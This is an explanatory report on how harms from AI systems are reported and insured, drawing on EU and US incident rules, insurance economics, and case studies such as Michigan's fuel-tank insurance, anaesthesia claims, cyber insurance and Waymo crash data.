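In Britain, who handles a complaint about an AI system depends on what the system was doing. The family of the man with the missed tumour could report the software to the medicines and medical devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. A rejected borrower could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a job applicant who suspected discrimination could go to an employment tribunal. If all three systems ran on the same model, probably none of these bodies would notice.

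The EU AI Act and several US states have created channels specifically for AI, and a think tank has proposed another for the United States.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act complaint | Anyone | A suspected breach of the Act | None |
| EU AI Act serious-incident report | The developer; a deployer must alert the developer and the authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach |
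| California's S.B. 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe or a dangerous loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York and Illinois laws | Large developers of such models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Proposed US database, voluntary track | Any company | AI incidents of all kinds | None |
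| Proposed US database, mandatory track | Organisations in healthcare and critical infrastructure | Severe incidents | For Congress to decide |

A complaint under the EU AI Act resembles a report to the General Dental Council. The authority must take it into account when deciding what to investigate, but has no duty to get the complainant any money. The authority should learn more from serious-incident reports, because they come from companies that can examine the system's records. But both the complaint and the reporting rules can leave gaps. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches and leaves physical injuries to the existing device rules. A report of the missed tumour would therefore go through the medical device system, while a report of a biased hiring tool would go through the AI one. The timing is also unsettled. Most of the Act's high-risk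 rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

The US state laws target much larger disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state will publish only anonymised summaries of the reports. The law also puts the duty to report on the company that built the model, so a hospital that misread one patient's scan while using it would not have to report the error. Smaller schemes impose more duties on deployers, such as the monthly reports Utah requires in its AI pilots, but they cover very few organisations.

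### Harm that nobody notices

The woman with the failed root canal knows that her tooth hurts and who treated it, but a person harmed by AI may not know that anything went wrong or that a computer was involved. The man with the missed tumour felt reassured by his X-ray result for six months. Even after the diagnosis, his family would have learned only that the clinic had missed something. They would have had to ask whether software had read the image first.

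People harmed by biased hiring or lending software may never find out. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, which looks the same whether the employer's software was biased or another candidate was better. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions, and usually only the employer or the developer can do that. The EU AI Act will require deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. That would give an applicant reason to suspect the software, but not enough information to show that it was wrong.

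Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give an example where even an expert investigation might fail. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. They accept that more visible accidents, such as a crash involving a self-driving car, are hard to hide.

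A harm becomes an AI complaint only if the victim notices it, suspects the AI, finds the right authority and bothers to write. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 10% suspect a mistake, a fifth of those suspect the software and a quarter of those complain. The authority receives five complaints. If a shop's chatbot misquotes prices to 100 customers and half of them complain, the authority receives 50. In this invented example, the less visible harm affects ten times as many people but produces a tenth as many complaints, so multiplying complaints by a standard factor would not fix the undercount.

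Reports by companies have a similar weakness. Under the EU AI Act, the 15-day reporting limit starts when the developer, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A clinic that never rechecks the scans its AI has cleared may never learn of an incident. It also has little incentive to look, since every error it finds could lead to a report, a lawsuit or both.

### Borrowing from aviation

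Aviation has dealt with part of this incentive problem. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. NASA removes their names, and the regulator gives them limited protection from penalties. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a similar database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

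The proposal has a voluntary track for routine incidents and a mandatory track for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where companies have the most to lose by reporting honestly. The voluntary track could start without a new law, but the mandatory one would probably need an act of Congress, which could also keep reports out of lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Aviation has a similar split, because pilots must report accidents outside the confidential scheme, which does not protect them from penalties over those accidents.

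CSIS describes "a remarkable consensus" behind the idea. In July 2026, 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations recommended a voluntary, anonymous database, and the Brussels think tank Bruegel wants a public EU registry. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical that insurers can make AI safer, also want governments to collect the data. They point out that US cyber insurers spent two decades without good figures on attacks, partly because companies had no duty to report most of them. But the proposals differ on whether companies should have to report and whether outsiders could read the reports, and those choices would largely determine what the database contains.

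Protecting those who report is harder on the voluntary track. A pilot has a reason to report a near miss because the aviation regulator can waive its own penalty. NIST doesn't fine hospitals or AI companies, so it has no penalty to waive. Without a new law, it also couldn't stop a patient's lawyer from demanding the report from the hospital that wrote it. Companies might still report trivial errors, but they would have good reason not to report serious ones.

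CSIS argues that sharing AI incidents is safer than sharing cyber incidents, because knowing that a system invented a medical code does not help an attacker. This is true of ordinary mistakes but less true of deliberate attacks on AI systems, since a detailed report could show others how to repeat them. Some of the database would therefore need to stay confidential.

Voluntary reports would also be a poor measure of how common a failure is. NASA warns against using its own database to estimate this, because people choose what to report and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. The reports are still useful for discovering that a failure exists. If four hospitals report that the software missed the same kind of shadow on chest X-rays, other hospitals using it can check for that failure.

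Pilots, however, usually know when they have nearly hit another aircraft. A clinic does not know when its AI has cleared a scan containing a tumour, so a promise of confidentiality will not help it report the miss. It would have to take a random sample of the scans the AI had cleared, ask radiologists to read them again, and report the number of misses and the number of scans checked.

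## Does compulsory insurance make the insured more careful?

A duty to insure can make a firm more careful, but only if the insurer charges less for safer behaviour or insists on it. Suppose a firm has £1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. A precaution costing £20,000 a year would halve that chance, which makes it worth taking because it prevents an average of £50,000 of harm a year (0.5% of £10 million).

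Without insurance, the firm has little reason to take a precaution that halves the chance of an accident. An accident can cost the firm no more than the £1 million it owns, so the precaution saves it only £5,000 a year on average. The other £45,000 of annual benefit goes to people the firm could not have compensated.

Suppose the law now makes the firm buy cover for the full £10 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a risk-based premium would be £100,000 a year without the precaution and £50,000 with it, so the firm spends £20,000 to save £50,000. If the insurer charges a flat premium instead, the precaution saves the firm nothing, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

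A low limit also weakens the incentive to take care. With a £2 million limit, the precaution cuts the risk-based premium from £20,000 to £10,000. A £10 million accident would still bankrupt the firm, so the precaution also saves it an expected £5,000 a year by protecting its own £1 million. The total saving of £15,000 is less than the precaution costs, and the precaution would pay for itself only if the limit were above £3 million.

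The table compares this firm with a richer one that runs the same risk but owns £20 million.

| Cover | Yearly saving from the precaution, firm with £1m | Yearly saving from the precaution, firm with £20m |
|---|---|---|
| None | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium | £0 | £0 |
| £2m limit, risk-based premium | £15,000 | £50,000 |
| £2m limit, flat premium | £5,000 | £40,000 |

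Compulsory cover can't improve the richer firm's incentives, because it can already pay for all the harm it causes, and may weaken them.

These calculations assume that the insurer notices the precaution and gives the firm full credit for it in the premium. With full cover, the poorer firm needs at least 40% of that credit to break even. The calculations also assume that every victim can claim successfully. If only a third of the harm led to payments, the precaution would cut the premium by at most about £16,700, and the firm would again do without it. An insurer that finds the precaution too hard to price could refuse to cover the firm until it takes the precaution. Under a duty to insure, the firm would then have to comply, find another insurer or stop operating.

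Owners may also have more to lose than the firm's present assets. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If those profits were worth more than £3 million today, the owners in the example would pay for the precaution without any insurance. But a firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident may cut its safety budget to survive. Studies that Trout cites link low operating margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries. A £100,000 premium could itself lead a small firm to spend less on safety.

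### When insurers do more good than harm

Trout combines these effects in a general model. It starts with the care that firms would take if they were rational and fully informed and the courts made them pay as the law intends. Real firms often take less, because they may lack the assets to pay, underestimate disasters they have never seen, or expect the government to rescue them. They may also hesitate to fund safety research that their rivals could copy. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurer tries to increase it with risk-based prices, inspections, conditions and its own research. Insured firms end up more careful than they would have been without insurance only if the insurer's efforts increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

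Insurance can therefore help most where firms' incentives are worst. Trout expects them to be worst for rare disasters that injure strangers, who can't punish a dangerous firm by going elsewhere as customers can. A job applicant rejected by biased software is a stranger in this sense. Trout notes that care also tends to fall further short when customers can't see how safe a product is. A clinic's patients are its customers, but few of them could judge how accurately its software reads scans.

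Whether insurers make the effort depends partly on the size of the customer. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, while small customers tend to get standard terms. This is a problem for a duty on deployers, because small deployers are the most likely to be judgment-proof and the least likely to be inspected. It is one reason Trout would impose a mandate on a few leading AI developers instead.

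Specialist insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, are better at making the insured more careful. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts its premiums according to what the inspectors find. It also has a monopoly on some of the cover that US plants must hold, so competitors can't easily benefit from its safety work. A mutual for hospitals that use diagnostic AI might behave similarly, but a general insurer selling a few hundred policies to small clinics probably would not.

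Harm that takes years to appear is harder for insurers to prevent. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the largest lawsuits came decades later. Raising a careless employer's premium was pointless if it had closed by then. A missed tumour usually comes to light much sooner, but a clinic could still use a poor AI system for several years before its claims record showed the problem.

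### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) make the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation*, arguing that insurers could do better than governments at giving people reasons to take care. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, they point out that regulators have no general advantage in information and are not paid for performance. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that insurers, by contrast, keep large databases of losses and compete for customers.

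An insurer that prevents an accident after selling a policy keeps the money it would have paid out. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. According to Trout, the insurers began crash-testing long before the federal road safety agency did and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurance makes people less careful, and that most of what insurers do merely recovers some of the lost care. They regard an excess, for example, as simply a part of the risk that nobody has insured. In the opening example, a firm with full cover, a flat premium and a £100,000 excess would save an average of £500 a year by taking the £20,000 precaution. Trout answers that even a small excess can change behaviour more than its size suggests. That may be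 true of frequent small losses, but £500 is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend £20,000.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition helps. If one insurer pays to make a clinic safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the clinic a lower price the next year. Compulsory insurance would stop the clinic from dropping its cover, but not from switching insurers.

Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short term by reducing its own customers' risks, but that insurers as a group depend on risk to stay in business and so have a long-term interest in preserving it. Other scholars dispute this. Compulsory cover would weaken insurers' motive to preserve risk, because customers would have to keep buying however safe they became, but premiums would still shrink as the risk did.

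A more practical worry is that insurers can sometimes reduce claims most cheaply by making them harder to win. Trout cites research by Talesh, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits and did less to promote a fair workplace. An insurer covering recruitment software might likewise ask for careful records of each decision but not for bias testing. Negligence law adds to the problem because a firm that follows normal industry practice is usually safe from liability. Insurers therefore have good reason to bring careless customers up to that standard, but less reason to raise it.

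The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government regulators, while Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether people take more care with insurance than without it. An insurer could regulate its customers' behavior better than a poorly informed government regulator and still leave them less careful than if they had no cover.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

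The best evidence that insurance prices affect how careful the insured are comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at US petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode and leak petrol into groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to show they could pay for a clean-up, either by buying insurance of at least $1 million per incident or by joining a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied what happened when Michigan replaced its fund with private insurance.

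Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, whatever its age or condition, and a petrol tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept the fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

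The insurers charged far more for dangerous tanks. In 2004 one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 for a new three-tank fibreglass system. For three bare-steel tanks from 1975, one quoted $3,800, another $5,610, and the third declined.

These differences were large enough to change an owner's decision. By the study's estimate, replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner in a state fund faced a similar cost but saved nothing on insurance.

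Yin and colleagues then compared leaks reported before and after the switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The rates below include sites that had closed.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

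Leaks fell everywhere, largely because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that meant about 3,200 fewer leaks, which avoided about $400 million in clean-up costs at an average of $125,000 each.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. In Michigan these stations cut their number of working tanks by 16%, while those in Illinois barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The ones Michigan lost had leaked more often, though it didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois.

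Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, which would make Michigan look better than it was. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors visited 30–40% of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois. Buyers also usually test a station's soil before the sale. But no one had good data on unreported leaks.

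Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. But catching up can't easily explain the whole result, since Michigan's leak rate was below Illinois's in most years after the switch. The larger weakness is that only one state in the study switched. Nine others later closed their funds, and the study recommended checking whether leaks fell there too.

The study shows that cover with risk-based prices produced fewer leaks than cover at a flat price. It doesn't show that compulsory insurance is better than none, because owners in all three states had to have cover. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, address that comparison in theory. They argue that insurance can work where fines do not, because a small firm can escape a fine by going bankrupt, whereas an insurer collects its premium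 before anything leaks.

### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Car insurance offers a more direct test of the duty to insure. Massachusetts introduced the first compulsory insurance law in 1927, and 45 US states had one by 1997. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 to see what happened to uninsured driving and road deaths.

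The compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. People may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous, which could distort a simple comparison of deaths across states, so Cohen and Dehejia used only the changes in insurance that came from the new laws. They estimated that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased deaths by about 2%. They attribute this to moral hazard, because drivers who bought insurance only when the law required it then had less to lose from an accident.

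At that rate, a fall of 2.4 points should have increased deaths by about 5%. The direct comparison doesn't clearly show this. In the main estimate, deaths fell slightly after a state made insurance compulsory, but in the four years around the change they rose slightly. Neither result was statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who illegally stayed uninsured drove more carefully, which offset some of the harm. If they are right, the laws made some drivers more careless and others more careful, and the overall effect on deaths is still unclear.

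The study's other main result supports the idea that liability affects how people drive. Some states passed "no-fault" laws, which limited injured people's right to sue the driver who hit them. These laws increased deaths by an estimated 6%, on top of any effect of compulsory insurance.

Insurers at the time had little way of knowing how carefully a customer drove from day to day. Trout cites a newer US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but the drivers who signed up also became about 30% safer. The study, like the fuel tanks, suggests that insurance encourages care when the insurer can observe and reward it.

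Moral hazard could be worse for AI deployers than for drivers. A careless driver may die in a crash, which is a strong reason to be careful whatever the policy covers, but a clinic's managers are in no physical danger when its software misses a tumour. They may care a great deal about their patients, but the clinic's financial incentive to be careful comes mostly from liability and reputation, and insurance removes much of the incentive from liability.

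### Pollution insurance in China

Evidence from Chinese factories is also discouraging. Trout cites two studies of pollution liability insurance. Insured firms seem to have become less careful in Chen and colleagues (2022), while Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement.

Trout attributes these results to the type of pollution. He argues that insurance seems to do little about frequent, minor releases and more about catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. But the tanks don't fit this explanation well. Before the switch, about one in 15 Michigan sites leaked each year, and the average clean-up cost was far below $100 million, Trout's own threshold for a catastrophe. A likelier reason for Michigan's success is that insurers could easily check a tank's age and material, whereas a factory's day-to-day emissions are much harder to check.

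### What anaesthetists learned from claims

Insurers can also help people avoid accidents by sharing what they learn from claims. In the mid-1980s, when US anaesthetists were paying some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files on closed claims. Anaesthetists read the files and used a standard format to record what had gone wrong. About a third of the first 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and most of those patients had died or suffered brain damage.

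The reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented many of these injuries. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. Harvard's teaching hospitals introduced monitoring standards in 1985, after heavy anaesthesia losses at their shared insurer. The society adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1986 and later added both measurements.

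Anaesthesia became much safer over this period, but it is hard to say how much the claims contributed. Cheney and colleagues (2006) analysed US claims for injuries between 1975 and 2000. The share involving death or permanent brain damage fell steadily, but the fall began before the new monitors were common and didn't speed up when their use rose from 6% of claims in 1985 to 70% in 1989. The claims also can't show how often anaesthesia harmed patients, because they don't include patients who came through safely.

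A randomised trial by Moller and colleagues (1993) also did not settle the question. Among 20,802 surgical patients, staff using pulse oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but there was no significant difference in deaths or overall complications. Deaths from anaesthesia were already so rare that even a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit. Better drugs, training and equipment probably saved lives as well.

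The reviews at least gave the profession a good idea of what to fix. Unlike Michigan's tank premiums, they could benefit anaesthetists without offering them a discount. A single insurer with a few dozen claims would have struggled to see the same pattern. The project depended on insurers sharing their files and suitable experts reading them, and a duty to insure doesn't automatically lead to either.

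### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is probably the closest precedent for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it has done little to make customers more secure. Insurers usually assessed companies with long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its protections. A company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a phone code, even if important accounts lacked it.

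Insurers couldn't measure security well, so they mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Companies that spent money on better protection often paid no less for insurance, like the firm with a flat premium in the opening example. An insurer that examined security more closely risked losing customers to a competitor with a shorter application form.

Insurers learned less from cyber claims than anaesthetists did from theirs. The lawyers whom insurers supplied to manage an attack sometimes kept details out of the record in case they were used in a lawsuit, so insurers didn't always know which protections a company had when an attack succeeded. Past claims were also a poor guide to new attacks. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

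Riedenstein (2025) takes a more favorable view in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Riedenstein writes that insurers grew nervous in the 2010s about risks they couldn't assess, and that protections such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which protections work best. Riedenstein doesn't compare insured companies with uninsured ones, so most companies might have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway as attacks became more common.

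Trout defends insurers' pricing in aggregate. In 2017, WannaCry cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of US cyber premiums. But by the article's own benchmark, a figure below 40% suggests that insurers were charging too much. Trout blames the heavier losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic. Trout also accepts that good overall results are little evidence that each company paid the right price. An insurer can profit while overcharging careful customers and undercharging careless ones.

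Trout thinks even crude premiums might do some good, because they make a risky activity more expensive and so discourage companies from doing too much of it. This could help for some uses of AI, but a clinic that paid a fixed premium per scan would have a reason to scan fewer patients, not to choose more accurate software. If it scanned fewer patients, it might miss more cancers.

Defenders of insurance can reply that cyber insurers failed because they lacked data and couldn't verify what customers told them. Schwarcz and Wolff partly agree, since they think earlier reporting rules would have strengthened the cyber insurance market. They also expect insurers to cope better with self-driving cars. Their doubts are about systems such as chatbots and AI agents, whose failures are more varied and harder to see, and for which experts haven't yet agreed on the best safeguards.

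Compulsory cover would have given cyber insurers more power over their customers, since a company they refused would have had to close or improve, but it wouldn't have helped them decide which companies to refuse. Regulators gave Michigan's tank insurers a great deal of help with that decision. Federal rules required leak detection on every tank system from 1993, state inspectors checked the sites, and owners who hid a leak risked large fines.

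## How does loss data on AI differ from loss data on dentistry?

Dental insurers can draw on decades of claims against dentists, whose work changes little from year to year. AI insurers have few past claims, and the systems they cover can change several times during a policy. A fault in one widely used model could also harm the customers of hundreds of deployers at once, whereas one dentist's error does not lead to claims against other dentists. Clinical records still solve part of the problem by showing what an injury costs.

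### From a claim rate to a price

Suppose 2% of dental practices face a claim each year and the average claim costs £20,000. The expected annual cost is then £400 per practice. If expenses and margin take up 35% of the premium, the remaining 65% must cover that £400, so the insurer charges £400 ÷ 0.65, or about £615.

The 2% rate is illustrative but plausible. At that rate, about half of dentists would face at least one claim in a 35-year career. Half of the dental professionals in IFF Research's survey had already faced one, and many presumably had years of work ahead, so the real rate may be higher.

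A real insurer has to estimate the rate from its records, and luck gets in the way. If it expects *n* claims, the standard deviation, or typical gap between the expected and actual number, is about √*n*. With 100 expected claims that is 10, an error of 10%. With 10,000 it is 100, an error of only 1%. Nine times out of ten, the count falls within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number. An insurer that wants to be within 5% of the true rate nine times out of ten therefore needs

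1.645 ÷ √*n* = 0.05,

which gives *n* ≈ 1,082 claims. At a 2% claim rate, that takes some 54,000 practice-years. The table shows how far the price could drift with fewer claims, though the method is rough for very small numbers.

| Claims in the records | Practice-years at a 2% claim rate | Margin of error, 90% confidence | Price the insurer might set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 | 67% | £200 to £1,030 |
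| 20 | 1,000 | 37% | £390 to £840 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 16% | £510 to £720 |
| 1,082 | 54,100 | 5% | £585 to £645 |

An insurer covering a quarter of the UK's 47,916 registered dentists would collect enough claims in about four and a half years, if each dentist counted as one practice. At the same claim rate, an insurer covering 300 clinics that use diagnostic AI would need 180 years.

Insurers can offer a rough discount long before they can set a precise price. Suppose one type of practice has a 2% claim rate and a safer type has 1%. With about 2,300 practice-years of records from each type, an insurer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total cost of claims is harder to predict than their number, because a few very large awards can account for most of the total. If the standard deviation of a claim's cost is twice the average cost, the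 insurer needs about 5,400 claims to estimate the total cost to within 5%.

In practice insurers don't wait for full records. They use credibility theory, a method for blending one customer's experience with that of a wider group. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the standard formula for the weight on the customer's own record:

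*Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*),

where *w* is the amount of experience. *K* is large when results are noisy or when members of the group differ little from one another. Suppose *K* is 50 practice-years and a dentist has gone five years without a claim. *Z* is 5 ÷ 55, or about 0.09, so the clean record lowers the estimated claim rate only from 2% to 1.8%, and the price from £615 to about £560.

An insurer can price a dentist's cover by combining the dentist's claims record with those of other dentists who do similar work. It's much less clear which group to use for a new AI X-ray system. The insurer could combine the system's record with those of earlier versions, rival products or radiologists who work without AI, and each choice might produce a different price.

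### What clinical insurers have on file

NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records 15,236 new clinical claims and reported incidents, including 12,001 under the main scheme for NHS trusts and 3,091 under the main scheme for general practice. NHS Resolution paid out £3,238.5 million on clinical cases that year: £2,427.9 million in damages to claimants, £622.2 million to their lawyers and £188.4 million for the NHS's own legal costs. Legal costs on both sides therefore made up a quarter of the total. An AI insurer should expect them to take at least as large a share, since both sides may need software experts as well as doctors.

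NHS Resolution also sorts claims by what went wrong. In 2025/26 it published reviews of GP claims over delayed cancer diagnosis and of claims over severe tears in childbirth. It also helped trusts compare their maternity claims with local data on health inequalities.

NHS Resolution's records also show how slowly claims arrive and settle. At the end of March 2026, it had provisions of £60.3 billion for claims it expected to pay later, nearly 19 times what it paid on clinical claims that year. NHS Resolution (2026) attributes the latest rise in new cases partly to greater NHS activity and partly to the lag between an incident and a claim.

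Insurers can correct for this lag if they know its usual pattern. Suppose an insurer has received eight claims about work done in 2024, and in earlier years only 40% of the eventual claims had arrived by this stage. It can expect 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20, in total. A new AI insurer has no earlier years to use as a guide. If it guessed that 80% of the claims had arrived when the true share was 40%, it would expect only ten and set aside half the money it needed.

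Even good clinical data has flaws. The number of clinical claims NHS Resolution closed fell by 30% in 2025/26, largely because it was moving to a new computer system. Its *Annual statistics* (2025) explains that each year's publication revises earlier figures as claims change status. A bad forecast is also less dangerous for NHS Resolution than for a private insurer, which could go bankrupt. NHS Resolution collects enough from its members and funders to pay each year's bills and holds no reserves for later ones, so a bad year means a bigger bill for the health service.

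Dental claims are harder to find, because NHS Resolution's schemes don't cover high-street dentistry. NHS Resolution's *Dentistry (FOI_7408)* records a request for dental claims against NHS trusts from 2020 to 2025, with the main injury, the main cause, the number settled and the damages. A dental insurer would want this information, but even a full answer would leave out most claims over ordinary fillings and root canals. Defence organisations and insurers hold the files on those claims, and there seems to be no public count.

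The United States has a better national record, the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in 1990. Insurers must report to it every malpractice payment they make for a dentist or doctor. It leaves out claims that ended without a payment and doesn't record how many patients each dentist treated, so it is more useful for studying the size of payments than the risk per visit.

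### How much of this helps with AI?

Existing data on the cost of an injury carries over best to AI. Courts compensate patients for the harm, so damages should be about the same whether software or a radiologist missed the tumour. An insurer covering an X-ray clinic that uses such software could estimate the average payment from ordinary claims over late cancer diagnosis, and an insurer covering recruitment software could start with past discrimination awards. This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which might cause very different kinds of harm, such as dangerous medical advice and libel.

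The frequency of claims is a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 clinics for a year without a claim. If the true claim rate were 1%, the chance of a claim-free year would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The insurer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but it can't tell 0.9% from 0.01%. With an average claim of £300,000, the right premium could be anything from a few pounds to about £4,600.

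The lag before claims arrive makes this worse. If only a tenth of eventual claims arrive within the first year, 300 recent clinic-years without a claim provide only as much information as 30 for which all claims have arrived, and the true claim rate could be as high as 10%. A new AI product can therefore look very safe to an insurer because claims have had little time to arrive.

Insurers also need a measure of exposure, the amount of activity that could lead to a claim. Hours and procedures work fairly well for dentists. The number of deployers is a poor measure for AI, because one clinic might run 2,000 scans a year through its software while a hospital group runs two million. Scans, job applications or loan decisions would be better units, and the deployer's computers probably record them already. But a scan of a healthy young adult carries less risk than a scan of a smoker with a cough,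 so the insurer would also need some information about the patients.

Dental claims name the person who did the work. A claim over a missed tumour may name only the clinic, and the insurer could file it with ordinary diagnostic errors without learning that software read the scan first. Some insurers may therefore already have AI losses in their files without knowing it. They could cheaply add questions to the claim form about which system and version the clinic used and whether a person checked the result. The answers would be of little help in determining whether the AI caused the harm, but insurers need them to count the claims that involve AI.

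AI systems also change faster than dentists do. A dentist's skill this year is a reasonable guide to their skill next year. If a developer released a new version of its X-ray software every six months, an insurer with 300 clinics would gather only 150 clinic-years of data on each version. At a 2% annual claim rate, that's three claims, most of which would arrive after the version had gone out of use. The insurer could combine versions to get a larger sample, but only by assuming that the updates made little difference, and whether they did is one of the things it most needs to know.

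### Counting lawsuits and incidents

Because there are so few AI claims to study, people often count lawsuits instead. CSIS quotes figures from Testudo Global, which sells AI insurance, showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year of that period. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 10 lawsuits to about 108 is the same percentage as a rise from 1,000 to 10,780.

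The use of generative AI also grew greatly in those years. If it grew twentyfold while lawsuits grew elevenfold, lawsuits per use would have fallen by almost half. Many of the best-known cases have little to do with deployers. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was with authors whose books it had copied. An insurer can't use either case to estimate how often a clinic's software will miss a tumour.

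Lawsuits are also a poor proxy for payments. Some lawsuits fail and cost the insurer only its legal fees, while many successful claims never become lawsuits. NHS Resolution kept 84% of clinical claims out of formal court proceedings in 2025/26, so a count of court cases would have missed those claims.

Incident reports have similar problems. Since 2021, the US federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, studied 736 crashes that happened on public roads while the automation was engaged. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) reports that only 22% were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Of these more serious crashes, 89 involved vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, 50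 involved Cruise and ten involved Zoox.

Companies have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the crash counts don't show whether Zoox was the safest. Its ten crashes might have happened over ten million miles or over one million. The reporting channels that lawmakers and think tanks have proposed for other kinds of AI would have the same weakness unless they also collected the number of scans, decisions or conversations.

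### What Waymo's record can and can't show

Waymo's mileage is the best evidence that some AI losses can be measured. IIHS compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven too few miles for a reliable result.

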